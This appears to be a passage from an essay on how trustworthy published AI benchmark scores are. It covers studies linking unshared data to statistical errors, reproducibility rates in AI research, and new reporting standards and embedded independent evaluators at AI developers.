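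### Do missing details go with errors?

None of these audits tested whether scores with missing details are wrong more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the fewest STREAM criteria, but its GPQA score was only 1.6 points above the re-test, a gap similar to those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. One model on one benchmark is very little evidence, and the best studies of this question come from other research.

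*Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) studied 49 psychology papers whose authors had been asked for their data. For 21 papers, the authors had shared some data. For the other 28, they had refused, ignored the request or promised data that never came. Wicherts and colleagues recalculated the p-values of 1,148 significant results from the other numbers printed in the papers. In the papers without shared data, 6.1% of the printed p-values were inconsistent with the recalculated ones, compared with 2.3% in the others. Seven papers, all without shared data, reported at least one result as significant that was not significant when recalculated.

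Papers without shared data also had weaker evidence. In those papers, 16.7% of the significant p-values were between 0.03 and 0.05, close to the usual cutoff for significance, compared with 9.1% in papers with shared data.

A larger study did not confirm the link between unshared data and errors. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the 2011 analysis from the original data, then applied it to 286 newer papers. Among the newer papers, those with shared data had an estimated 17% fewer inconsistent results, a difference well within the range of chance. The original study's estimate was 56% fewer. Errors that changed a result's significance appeared in 7.9% of papers without shared data and 6.5% of papers with it. Only seven of 96 reasonable variants of the main analysis gave a significant result.

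Claesen and colleagues concluded that there was no robust evidence of a link between shared data and fewer errors. But their 95% interval runs from 47% fewer errors in papers with shared data to 31% more, so their study doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. Their estimate differs from the 2011 study's by only about 1.5 standard errors. An average of the two, weighted by precision, gives 30% fewer errors, with an interval from about half as many to slightly more. That average leaves out three other large studies by Nuijten and colleagues in 2017, which Claesen and colleagues say found no convincing link. Any real effect is therefore probably smaller than the 2011 study suggested.

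The link between missing details and wrong numbers may be even weaker for AI companies, which have commercial and security reasons to withhold details even when their numbers are right. An arithmetical contradiction is a stronger sign of error. In the survey of psychology papers that introduced the GRIM test, all nine data sets that the researchers obtained confirmed an error, although with so few cases the long-run confirmation rate could be as low as 72%.

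### Reproducing AI research

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 whose data they could get, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies that had shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that had shared only data (33%). If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

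A result may be correct even if researchers fail to reproduce it. Without the original code, the researchers had to write their own, and they often ran out of time. In five of the ten unsuccessful attempts with data only, they obtained no result to compare with the published one. Sharing code makes a result easier to check, which could account for much of the gap even if both groups of papers were equally accurate.

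The study is more informative about which omissions mattered. The researchers could not reproduce any of the five studies whose data did not match the version available online, or any of the four that did not describe how they divided data between training and testing. Four studies had not specified random seeds, and none of those attempts failed. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that readers of AI reports should worry more about an unclear set of test items than about a missing technical setting. The figures for Claude in Chrome and GPT-5 also depended on which attacks or tasks the developer had counted.

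The two success rates now support a much broader claim. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check the documentation in 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The researchers then estimated how many papers were reproducible by assuming success rates of 86% and 33%. For 2024, when another 27% of papers had open data but no code, the sum is

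0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

so they put the reproducible share at 64%, up from 28% in 2014.

The documentation figures come from tens of thousands of papers, but the success rates come from only 22. The 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 97% for six successes out of seven papers and 15% to 58% for five out of 15. Using both lower ends in the sum gives 35%, and using both upper ends gives 78%. Coakley and colleagues describe the estimate as inferred from documentation and show an interval around it. They also assume that success rates measured on papers from 2012 to 2016 still held in 2024, and a larger sample of papers from 2012 to 2016 could not establish that.

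### Why a common sign is a weak one

Even if missing details did go with errors, a sign that nearly every score carries could not single out the bad ones. Suppose a share e of all published scores are wrong, and a share s carry some warning sign. The share of flagged scores that are wrong can be at most

e / s

because there are no other wrong scores to find. If 10% of scores are wrong and 96.5% lack a basic setting, at most 10.4% of the flagged scores are wrong. A reader who sees that the temperature is missing has learned almost nothing about whether that score is correct. A sign carried by 12% of scores could in principle raise the probability from 10% to 83%.

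Researchers could measure how well the signs work by checking whether organisations disagree more about scores with missing settings. The Evaluation Cards database is not yet suited to this, because only about six of its 181 comparable groups would have complete documentation if it were as rare among them as among all results. A better test would be to take a random sample of published scores, record which signs each one has, and then re-run the evaluations.

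### Standards and embedded evaluators

Governments have begun to publish advice on reporting. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy in general, and wants evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Doing so would settle what a plus-or-minus figure like DeepScaleR's on AIME refers to. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to state what decision a test is meant to inform and to document its metrics, data and procedure.

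Such advice helps only if developers follow it, and it leaves them in charge of the measurement. The essay on evaluations proposes that independent organisations run all the benchmarks in launch posts, using a standard setup and, if the company wishes, the company's own setup too. The author compares this to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. Carmakers complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The author admits that AI companies have little incentive to volunteer, since unclear comparisons currently suit all of them, and suggests that large customers could require independent tests before signing contracts.

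Outside checks of safety claims have gone further. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* described these checks as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment exercises in 2026, in addition to its reviews of developers' reports.

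Since autumn, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. The agreements for METR's earlier reviews let Anthropic veto reports. It cannot veto reports by the six staff, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four groups of embedded evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

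Embedded evaluators could see the records that outsiders lack in most of the cases above, including unpublished runs, discarded variants and results for each item. They can check a particular figure only if the agreed scope allows it, and readers may be unable to follow the check if the report is heavily redacted, as METR's November review of Anthropic was. Customers choose between models in the weeks after a launch, so they may have signed contracts before a delayed correction appears.
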